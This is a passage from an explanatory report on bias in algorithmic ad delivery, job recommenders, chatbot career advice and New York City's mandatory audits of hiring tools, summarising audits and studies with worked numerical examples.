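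The settlement does not require every advert to have a low variance. Meta and the Justice Department agreed instead on coverage, the percentage of housing adverts whose variance must be within 10%, and a smaller percentage that must be within 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), issued in October by the consultancy that checked Meta's compliance, and an earlier report that Guidehouse issued in March give the results for two four-month periods. These are the figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions:

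| | Target | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets apply to all adverts with at least 300 impressions. Meta met every target in both periods, most narrowly in late 2023, when 81.3% of adverts with at least 300 impressions were within 10% on race, against a target of 80.1%.

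A variance of 10% can still leave a small group with few impressions. If Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience but receive 2% of the impressions, and white users receive the other ten percentage points, the variance is 10%. The advert counts as a success at the 10% level, although Black users received only one-sixth of the impressions that the baseline implies. Even in a balanced audience, if men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, men get only 67% as many as women. That would fail employment regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb if it applied to adverts.

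Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice. For each advert, Guidehouse received the total number of impressions that went to each group and the total that the eligible audience had received in the previous month. It used these totals to recalculate the variance of every housing advert, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms that Meta applied the formula correctly, but not that the totals were accurate.

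Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it created artificial data to test how Meta sampled audiences and estimated race. It found that Meta's sampling was consistent with random selection. While examining the results of these tests, Meta discovered that a fault had made some real samples too small in late 2023. About one in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the fault could not have changed the verdict for that period.

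Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no adverts of its own and received no information about costs. It could therefore have missed an error in Meta's counts, and it could not tell whether advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advert twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Advertisers must declare adverts for housing, jobs or credit, and doing so turns the system on. Running a housing advert without declaring it would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers used other adverts and declared one copy of each as housing. The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

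Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested each advert three times for sex and three times for race, which made 36 pairs of campaigns.

The system reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system, so there was less to correct.

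The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts that ran with the system on. This favours the system, because the adverts that define an average tend to lie close to it. But the researchers also estimated how many people in each group Meta had matched to real accounts, and this gave almost the same baseline (43% Black instead of 42%), so the improvement on race is unlikely to come from the choice of baseline.

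With the system on, however, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a given number of people rose by 12.02%. The two copies of each advert used separate audiences to stop them bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have differed between them. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem, but the figures would still include any other effect of the housing label on delivery.

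The researchers then labelled the hair-product advert as employment or credit instead of housing. Black people made up 60% to 65% of its audience without the system, 43% to 44% under the housing label, and 55% to 60% under the employment and credit labels. Variance remained above 10% under the employment and credit labels. Meta had not promised to meet the housing targets for employment or credit adverts, and the researchers recommend that it publish whatever targets it does use.

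This comparison used a single advert for a hair product, so it is limited evidence about real vacancies. It also measured only race. But it suggests that the racial skew Ali and colleagues found in job adverts in 2019 may have persisted after Meta introduced the system. How well the system corrects skew by sex in job adverts remains an open question.

### Whether the targets measure the right thing

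Imana and colleagues also argue that Meta could meet the housing targets without giving more people a chance to see the adverts, because the targets count impressions rather than people. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has 100 impressions. In a balanced audience, the variance for sex is then zero, even though a hundred times as many men saw the advert. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an advert.

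Coverage also gives every advert the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Because 19% of adverts are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle leave its largest campaigns uncorrected. The researchers examined about 32,900 American political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. The 5% limit allows 39% of adverts to exceed it, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3%. Housing adverts may not follow the same pattern, and the calculation doesn't show that Meta has left its largest campaigns uncorrected. The researchers suggest preventing this by setting separate targets for small and large campaigns.

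The targets also allow what critics call levelling down, in which the platform removes a disparity by giving the better-served group less. If 600 women and 400 men see an advert once each, the platform can balance the audience by showing it to 200 more men or to 200 fewer women. The researchers looked for this in their six comparisons of the hair-product advert, and in four of them both groups saw less of the advert with the system on. Six comparisons of one advert are too few to establish how often this happens, but the overall fall in reach also suggests levelling down.

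*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) makes the same criticisms for lawyers and enforcement agencies. Two of the researchers gave feedback on it, so it isn't independent support. Ebadolahi adds that the system does not protect against discrimination based on a combination of traits. An advert shown only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, could count as balanced by both sex and race even though no Black woman saw it.

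Splitting the budget by group may avoid some of the cost. In 36 further comparisons, Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The split campaigns usually reached more people in every group than one $20 campaign under Meta's system, and at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, however. Meta would have to divide the budget itself for housing and job adverts, because it does not let ordinary advertisers target those by gender. Separate budgets for each race might also invite a claim of disparate treatment. Such a claim would be harder to make against the existing model, because its inputs do not include anyone's race.

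Meta says the system does what the settlement asked. Meta (2023) wrote that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an advert even when the advertiser cannot target by age, gender or postcode, and that the system brings the audience closer to the one the advertiser selected. Austin wrote that approaches to fairness in advertising were still developing and that Meta could not wait for agreement before acting. Austin also cited the reviewer's findings that the company had met its targets. The independent test supports Meta on that narrower point, at least for adverts labelled as housing. Austin's account predates the evidence on reach and cost, and the settlement set no limit on either.

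### Estimating race from names and addresses

Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that combines a person's surname with the area where they live. American regulators and researchers use BISG widely, including in studies of lending. In its simplest form:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

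The symbol ∝ means that the results for all races are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of Americans with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 5 in 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain area. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 5, or 0.6 to 2.0, so someone with that surname in that area has a 77% chance of being Black. The method assumes that surnames and places are unrelated within each race, which is only roughly true.

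Meta converts these probabilities into categories, counting a person as Black if the estimate for that group is above 50%. Someone with a 51% chance of being Black then counts the same as someone with a 99% chance. Guidehouse found that both variance and coverage were sensitive to the threshold, but accepted 50% because it is standard practice.

Mistakes in these categories tend to make an audience look more even than it is. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and 65% of an advert's impressions go to Black users. The true variance is 0.15. If the method mislabels one person in five in each group, it still estimates that the eligible audience is 50% Black, but it estimates that Black users received 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of impressions. The measured variance is 0.09, so the advert passes.

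*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies the same problem in outside audits that compare two adverts. It uses theory and simulated adverts to show that mislabelling people can hide real skew, particularly when the skew is small or the advert has few viewers. It proposes a correction based on how often the method mislabels members of each group. Meta has acknowledged that BISG misclassifies people, but it is unclear whether its system accounts for these errors.

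The researchers cite work on Uber users in which methods for inferring race sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, although the methods could still be useful for finding a disparity's direction. The simple calculation above assumes that mistakes are equally common in both groups and unrelated to who sees the advert. This fails if an advert mostly reaches Black users in largely white areas, because the method will mislabel a larger share of its viewers than of the audience as a whole.

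The paired test of the housing label is somewhat reassuring because it used race records from North Carolina's voter files instead of Meta's estimates. As in the earlier audits, the researchers inferred viewers' race from their location. The audiences did not stay uneven by this measure, as they would have if Meta's system had been balancing only its own mistaken categories. The researchers did not test the effect on Hispanic users or repeat the test with the locations swapped.

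Meta's calculation leaves out impressions for users whose sex or postcode area is unknown, or whose area is too small for a reliable estimate. It also leaves out some adverts with small daily audiences. Guidehouse concluded that, in the periods it checked, these gaps were too small to affect whether Meta met its targets.

Gaps of this kind matter more on Google, where many people search without logging in. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with an American state agency that wanted its adverts for small-business help to reach men and women equally. The adverts had gone disproportionately to people Google labelled male. Separate campaigns for each gender could have corrected this, but they would have missed everyone whose gender Google had failed to infer, because Google does not let advertisers target those people.

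Corpus and Koenecke note that these people are more likely to have little online history, which is linked to low income, or to be non-binary. The researchers therefore designed a split budget that also included unknown users. It reduced the skew towards men and cost less than targeting everyone by gender, but the result was less even. An audit that drops unknown users could report perfect balance for a campaign that excludes some of the people a public agency most wants to reach.

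### After court oversight

The settlement had a four-year term. When the two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, the US Department of Justice said Meta would be subject to court oversight and regular review until 27 June 2026. The two sides could have jointly asked the court to amend the agreement before then. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Meta still uses the system for housing adverts.

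Some related rules stayed in force after that date. ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*, a record kept by a website that tracks companies' terms, shows that in August 2026 Meta still required advertisers to declare housing, job and financial adverts and to use only approved targeting options. These rules limit the audience an advertiser can choose, so Meta could keep them and still stop correcting who in that audience sees the advert.

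The Justice Department had promised not to sue Meta over the same housing allegations during the agreement's term. Even without that promise, a new federal case based on unequal effects looks unlikely, because the department's lawyers declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional less than three weeks before the term was due to end. The end date made no legal difference for job and credit adverts, because the settlement had never covered them.

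## Whether job recommenders show men and women different jobs

Job sites recommend vacancies to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. On China's four largest job boards, men and women with otherwise identical profiles saw mostly the same jobs, with small differences in pay and larger differences in wording. LinkedIn has published several ways to measure and correct such differences, but outsiders have checked little of that work.

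### How a job site matches people to jobs

MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) describes three kinds of data behind most recommendations. Users enter some of it, such as their skills and past jobs. The site infers more from people with similar skills, experience and interests. It also records behaviour, such as which vacancies a user opens and how often they reply to recruiters. According to John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president, most matching software is designed to generate applications.

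A shop only needs the customer to want what it recommends, but a job recommendation achieves little if the employer rejects the applicant. Job sites can therefore learn from recruiters as well as job seekers, using recruiters' profile searches, résumé downloads and replies to applications.

Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, give the formula behind an older version of InstaJob, LinkedIn's alerts for new vacancies. An alert is worth 0 if the member doesn't apply, 1 if they apply and the recruiter shows interest, and α if they apply and the recruiter doesn't. LinkedIn keeps α secret, but it lies between 0 and 1. The software predicts this value for each member and vacancy:

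score = P(apply) × [P(interest | apply) + α × P(no interest | apply)]

Suppose α is 0.2 and two members each have a 50% chance of interesting a recruiter if they apply. If one member has a 10% chance of applying and the other 5%, their scores are 0.06 and 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.05, only the first gets the alert, although recruiters would be equally interested in both.

### Identical men and women on Chinese job boards

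Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created 2,240 fictitious profiles on the four Chinese job boards in 2020 and 2021. Each male profile was paired with a female one that had the same education, experience, salary, current job and desired job, and differed only in name and declared gender. The pairs covered 35 types of job on each board, four cities and two age groups. The researchers logged in to both profiles in a pair at the same moment and recorded the jobs at the top of each recommendation list.

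On average, 87.6% of the jobs in a list also appeared in the counterpart's list. The other 12.4% differed in several ways:

| | Jobs shown only to men, compared with jobs shown only to women | Difference across the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience required | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
| Employers with at least 1,000 staff | 2.7 percentage points more common | 0.3 points more common |
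| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 less |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more | 0.02 more |

The pay gap across the whole list was about 390 yuan a year, compared with an average advertised salary of about 206,000 yuan. Education requirements did not differ significantly.

The researchers rated the 172 most common words and phrases in the adverts for gender stereotyping, using earlier studies, two surveys and ChatGPT. Adverts shown only to women more often mentioned patience, carefulness, flexible hours, parental leave and physical appearance. Adverts shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, night work, overtime and working under pressure.

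The 12.4% figure is not itself a measure of bias, because two identical men might also get slightly different lists, by chance or because a site spreads applicants across vacancies. The consistent differences in wording, experience and employer size are better evidence. They were present at the first login, before any clicks or views by recruiters, so the boards' software must have used the declared gender or, less plausibly, the name, and Chinese law allowed it to do so.

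The audit isolates the effect of gender well, but it misses much of what real people experience. Because both members of each pair wanted the same narrow type of job, the audit could not detect whether a site steered women from engineering into administration.

### How the lists changed with use

Two weeks after the first login, the researchers logged in to each profile again and applied for the top ten jobs on its list. They repeated this twice, at two-week intervals, and recorded the recommendations before and after each batch of applications.

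The share of recommended jobs that differed within a pair rose from 9.7% at the first login to 12.2% two weeks later and 17.6% by the end. The first rise came before the profiles had applied for anything, so Zhang and Kuhn attribute it to recruiters finding and viewing the profiles during those two weeks. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also had lists that differed more. Further tests suggested that this pattern was not entirely due to busy job markets, which could produce both more views and more varied recommendations.

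The gap between women's and men's lists grew significantly for only one job characteristic, stereotypically female wording, where it rose from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations. The gaps in pay, experience and employer size did not grow significantly. The differences at first login were large enough to account for nearly all the average bias in the experiment. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the bias exists from the start, but weaker evidence that it grows with use.

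The growth also depends on which jobs the profiles applied for, and they applied for whatever the boards put at the top. A woman who ignored stereotyped suggestions might see fewer of them over time, and one who preferred such jobs might see more.

### Bias when a site leaves gender out

LinkedIn excluded names, age, gender and race from its matching software, but MIT Technology Review reports that the software referred more men than women for open roles. Jersin attributes this to differences in how men and women use the site. Men are more likely to apply for jobs that ask for more experience than they have, while women tend to apply when they meet the requirements. Software that learns from applications may then recommend more senior jobs to men than to equally qualified women.

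Recommendations based on past applications can widen such a difference. Suppose a site shows a woman equal numbers of senior and junior jobs, and she applies for 10% of the senior ones and 20% of the junior ones. A third of her applications are then for senior jobs. If the site makes senior jobs a third of her next list and she applies at the same rates, only a fifth of her next applications are for senior jobs. Repeating this reduces the senior share of her list from 50% to 33%, 20% and then 11%, although her preferences never changed. The site could prevent this by counting applications per job shown instead of total applications. Her rate for senior jobs would always be half her rate for junior ones, so her list would stay at one-third senior.

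In 2021, other large sites handled the problem differently. Monster also learned from behaviour but did not correct its recommendations, and it relied on employers to report whether the candidates were representative. ZipRecruiter's chief executive said its software ignored names and came as close as possible to judging people on merit, but the company would not discuss how it worked.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of recruiter searches

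*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a correction that LinkedIn introduced in 2018. When a recruiter searches for candidates, the software finds members who meet the criteria and ranks them by the predicted chance of a successful hire. It then reorders the list so that the gender mix near the top matches the mix among everyone who met the criteria. If 40% of them are women, at least two of the top five and four of the top ten must be women. At each position, the software picks the highest-scoring candidate who keeps the list within these limits.

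The researchers measure the remaining imbalance as

skew = ln(group's share of the top results ÷ group's share of qualified candidates)

A skew of 0 means a group's share of the top results matches its share of qualified candidates. If women are 60% of qualified candidates but 30% of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.3/0.6), or −0.69.

In a three-week live test, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters and other users of its search tool. Results were representative in 95% of searches with reordering and 33% without it. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender had on average about 99% of its proportional share with reordering and 77% without it (a skew of −0.01 instead of −0.26). Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number that candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the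 system to all users of the tool.

The 33% figure makes the original ranking look worse than it may have been. A list counts as representative only if neither gender falls below its minimum at any position. When half the candidates are women, the list must contain equal numbers of men and women from the top down to every even-numbered position, and even a randomly ordered list would usually fail. The 95% figure mostly shows that the software followed the rule. The unchanged number of messages is more informative, because LinkedIn did not control it directly. But the results do not include how many of those messages went to women, or how many women got jobs.

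The correction also depends on the recruiter's search terms. If a recruiter searches for a job title that few women have held, the system treats the matching candidates as the qualified pool and preserves their gender mix.

### Measuring inequality between users

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, looked for gaps between LinkedIn users without choosing the groups in advance. They used the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

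A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ mean of x

Here x might be the number of job applications each user makes, and ε measures how much the company dislikes inequality. If one user makes nine applications and another makes one, the index at ε = 0.5 is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A manager with that ε would be equally happy if each user made four applications, although the total would be 20% lower.

LinkedIn calculated the index for both groups in thousands of A/B tests. Instant alerts for new jobs raised activity and made both engagement and applications more equal. Members with weaker professional networks gained more, probably because they were less likely to hear of jobs through contacts. The researchers also suggest that some people, particularly women, are less likely to apply when a vacancy already has many applicants, so an early alert helps them. The size of these effects is unknown because LinkedIn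 multiplied the figures by a random number before publishing them, to keep the real ones confidential.

The index does not measure who gains and who loses. If a change shifted applications from very active women to inactive men, inequality between users would fall, but women as a group would lose out. LinkedIn's researchers therefore present it as a supplement to comparisons between groups.

### When a fairness correction favours men

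Yu and Saint-Jacques used a form of calibration to test LinkedIn's job alerts. Among members who scored just high enough to get an alert, men applied and attracted recruiters' interest more than women with similar scores, so the software had underestimated the men. Correcting the scores would have sent more alerts to men and fewer to women, and raised the total value of the alerts by almost 1%. LinkedIn withheld the number of alerts that would have moved.

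The test takes the behaviour of applicants and recruiters as given. If women hesitate to apply, or recruiters overlook their applications, an alert to a woman is less likely to succeed, so the test counts a lower score as accurate. Yu and Saint-Jacques, who did the work as LinkedIn employees, separate the algorithm's errors from human bias because the remedies differ. They suggest showing hesitant applicants a message such as "you are in the top 10% of applicants".

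LinkedIn's later framework, described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), also separates equal treatment by the algorithm from "product equity", which covers wider efforts to reduce unequal outcomes. For people the software ranks, such as candidates in a recruiter's search, equal treatment means calibration. For people viewing job recommendations, it means only that the service meets a minimum standard for every group, because LinkedIn does not think those recommendations allocate something scarce. That standard does not require equally qualified men and women to see equally senior jobs.

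The company acknowledges that equal treatment in this sense may preserve existing inequality, and may even harm under-represented groups. It assigns the remedy to product equity, which includes prompting recruiters to widen their searches. The framework also proposes using perhaps 5% of sessions to show promising people the software has too little data on. If recruiters or other members respond well, the software learns to recommend those people.

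All these accounts come from people who worked at LinkedIn and used data that outsiders cannot inspect. The 2023 framework includes only a commitment to explore outside audits. Imana and colleagues found little gender skew in independent tests on LinkedIn, but they tested paid adverts, not these recommendations.

### Audits of other job sites

*Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, is an external audit of the résumé search engines that recruiters use on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. It covers search results for 35 job titles in 20 American cities, with 855,000 candidates in total. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites the study as evidence of gender disparities in résumé rankings.

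*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidates chosen by recruiters with those suggested by software at the Danish site Jobindex. The software's lists were less balanced and consistently under-represented women, though its highest-ranked suggestions were fairer. Balance improved when recruiters spent more effort on the candidates' CVs. The researchers call the software "our" algorithm, so this was not an outside audit.

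Galdón-Clavell independently audited Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Men's and women's overall outcomes were statistically indistinguishable, but the audit found pay disparities within 15 of 20 sectors. For vacancies in the middle salary range, the impact ratio for women on the shortlist was 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. These figures cover the whole process, in which staff chose search terms and picked from the results. The supplier did not disclose how its software ranked people, and the agency kept no record of whom the searches left out. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so differences in qualifications may explain part of the gap.

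### Job advice from language models

People can now ask a chatbot which jobs would suit them, and its answers vary even when nothing about the person changes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gave language models matched male and female résumés and compared the top five job titles they suggested. It measured overlap as the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across both lists. The overlap ranged from 0.13 for a Mistral model to 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini, or roughly one to three shared titles out of five.

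A smaller check with GPT-4o-mini suggests that this difference comes from random variation between answers rather than from gender. Two answers to the same prompt had an overlap of 0.52, and answers for a man and a woman had an overlap of 0.53. The check used only eight résumés and one model, so it does not rule out gender differences in other models. But it shows that an audit of a chatbot needs to measure how much its answers to the same prompt vary.

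*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 fictitious Italian graduates, half of them women. Neither the jobs nor the industries differed significantly by gender, but the adjectives ChatGPT-5 used to describe the graduates did. With 12 graduates of each gender, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in jobs.

The evidence is clearer for pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), language models recommended salaries for men and women with identical qualifications. Stating that the candidate was male raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. In a second experiment, which signalled gender only through names, every model recommended higher salaries for men, by $1,594 to $15,915. A chatbot could suggest the same jobs to a man and a woman but advise the woman to ask for a lower salary.

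Removing names would not always hide gender, because many languages have masculine and feminine forms of job titles. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) proposes testing for gender bias by searching with both forms of a title and measuring how similar the two rankings are.

### What a fair list would look like

Zhang and Kuhn ask how much bias, if any, a job recommender should have. Their profiles did not mention preferences about hours or travel, so the boards in effect used gender as a proxy for them. This can save time for a woman who wants flexible hours, and earlier research has found that women are on average more willing to give up pay for flexibility. But it makes the search harder for a woman who would work nights for a higher salary.

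Recommending jobs based on behaviour is easier to justify when a site relies on a person's own choices. If a woman repeatedly ignores jobs that involve long trips, showing her fewer of them is useful and treats her the same as a man who also ignores them. Forcing men's and women's lists to match would override some of those choices, and applicants and employers would waste time on poor matches.

The case for correction is that people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. As with Facebook's job adverts, it partly reflects what the site showed them. Zhang and Kuhn point out that men and women can therefore appear to choose stereotyped jobs when they have seen different vacancies. A woman may also avoid a senior post because she expects the employer to reject her.

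Basing recommendations on people's past behaviour seems reasonable for hours, travel and location, which are largely matters of taste. It is harder to defend for seniority, where a site could rely more on qualifications and less on how boldly someone has applied in the past. Zhang and Kuhn suggest asking people what they want, which would help those with unusual preferences as well as typical ones. Some people will still aim too low when asked, so a site would also need to show them a few jobs above the level they usually apply for.

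## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the world's first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law limits the usual freedom of employers and software companies to decide whether outsiders may test their hiring tools. Employers who use certain tools to screen applicants must publish audit figures by sex and race. Few have published any, and many of the published figures are poor evidence of how a particular employer's tool treats its applicants.

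### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about people applying for a job or promotion, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must first post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

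The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a résumé-scoring tool, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample therefore needs an audit. An employer that uses the same tool but gives each factor a third doesn't need one, unless it lets the score overrule the other factors. The rule also covers only tools in which a computer helps to choose the inputs and their weights, so a formula whose weights a manager sets by hand is exempt even if it is biased.

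The law applies from the first screening of applications to the final choice, but it covers only people who have applied for a specific job. Under DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a company needs no audit for software that scans a bank of résumés, contacts possible candidates or invites applications. That excludes much of LinkedIn's recruiter search and the delivery of job adverts on Facebook. Auditors must test for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they need not test for differences by age, disability or religion.

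A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on employers, not the companies that build the software. An employer can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on its jobs page, and it doesn't have to offer another way of being assessed, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

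### How auditors calculate the ratios

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the women's ratio is 0.98. The ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is less reliable because it is based on only 17 applicants.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish the group's numbers and explain the omission. This keeps auditors from drawing conclusions from very few people, but it also lets them omit the ratios for small groups year after year.

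Many tools give a score and leave the employer to choose a pass mark. For these, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ members of the group in the sample

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. This measure can miss differences among the top scorers, which matter because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview. Before the city adopted the rule, Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, warned that some distributions of scores could make the measure misleading, in a comment published with DCWP's *Automated Employment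 Decision Tools (Updated)*.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and does not use the four-fifths rule of thumb. DCWP's guidance states that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results. An employer can therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

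### When several employers pool their data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants the tool has assessed. The auditor can't fill gaps by inferring race from names and addresses, as Meta does for its adverts. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for the test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from.

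Employers that use the same tool may also pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling helps small employers, whose own applicants may be too few for a reliable ratio, but it can also hide a disparity at every employer in the pool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
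|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.00 |

Both employers select women at a lower rate than men, yet in the pooled data women have the highest selection rate and men's impact ratio is 0.63. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because most of the women applied to employer A, which selects 64% of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer B, which selects 19%. Both employers could comply with the law by posting the pooled figures.

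Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer has. If A selected 80% of both sexes and B selected 20% of both, and most women applied to B instead, the pooled ratio for women would be 0.47. The same errors can occur within one company that combines applicants for different jobs. An auditor can avoid them by calculating the ratio separately for each employer and job before combining the data. The rule's minimum requirements don't include this step, but auditors may go beyond them.

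### Why a missing audit is not proof of a breach

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites for audits five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers argue that nobody outside a company can tell whether it is breaking the law, so the lack of published audits doesn't show that most employers were. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the tool's score doesn't outweigh the other factors. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish the result. Applicants may also have received notices by email, which the students would not have seen. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can count only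 the employers that comply, "null compliance".

Employers have a financial reason not to publish audits with poor results. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. This may also explain why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. If employers with worse results tend not to publish, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

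*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies thought theirs fell outside it. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from vendors, the companies that built the tools, though auditors working for employers often have to depend on vendors. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The city bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it doesn't approve or license auditors.

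The study concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some of its authors were not neutral observers, since they had belonged to groups that commented on the draft rule. The interviews also took place in the law's first six months. But readers can easily check the study's account of the definition against the rule, and that account is consistent with the small number of audits.

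### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, FAccT 2025) analysed 116 audits in 44 reports, all that the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, even though nearly all ratios were above it, because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 23, as the city's worked example does, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. Low ratios were common enough to deserve investigation, but many may have come from small groups and chance. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

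Missing information makes the ratios still less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but they calculate the ratios as if those people had never applied. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group at a time:

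lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the ratio of their selection rate to that of white applicants is 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

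Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show that a reported ratio of 0.85 may be weak evidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8, but neither is an estimate of how many tools have a disparity.

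Gerchick and colleagues also found problems with the audit data. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores would show no consistent disparity whatever the real tool did, so the audit did not test the tool. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

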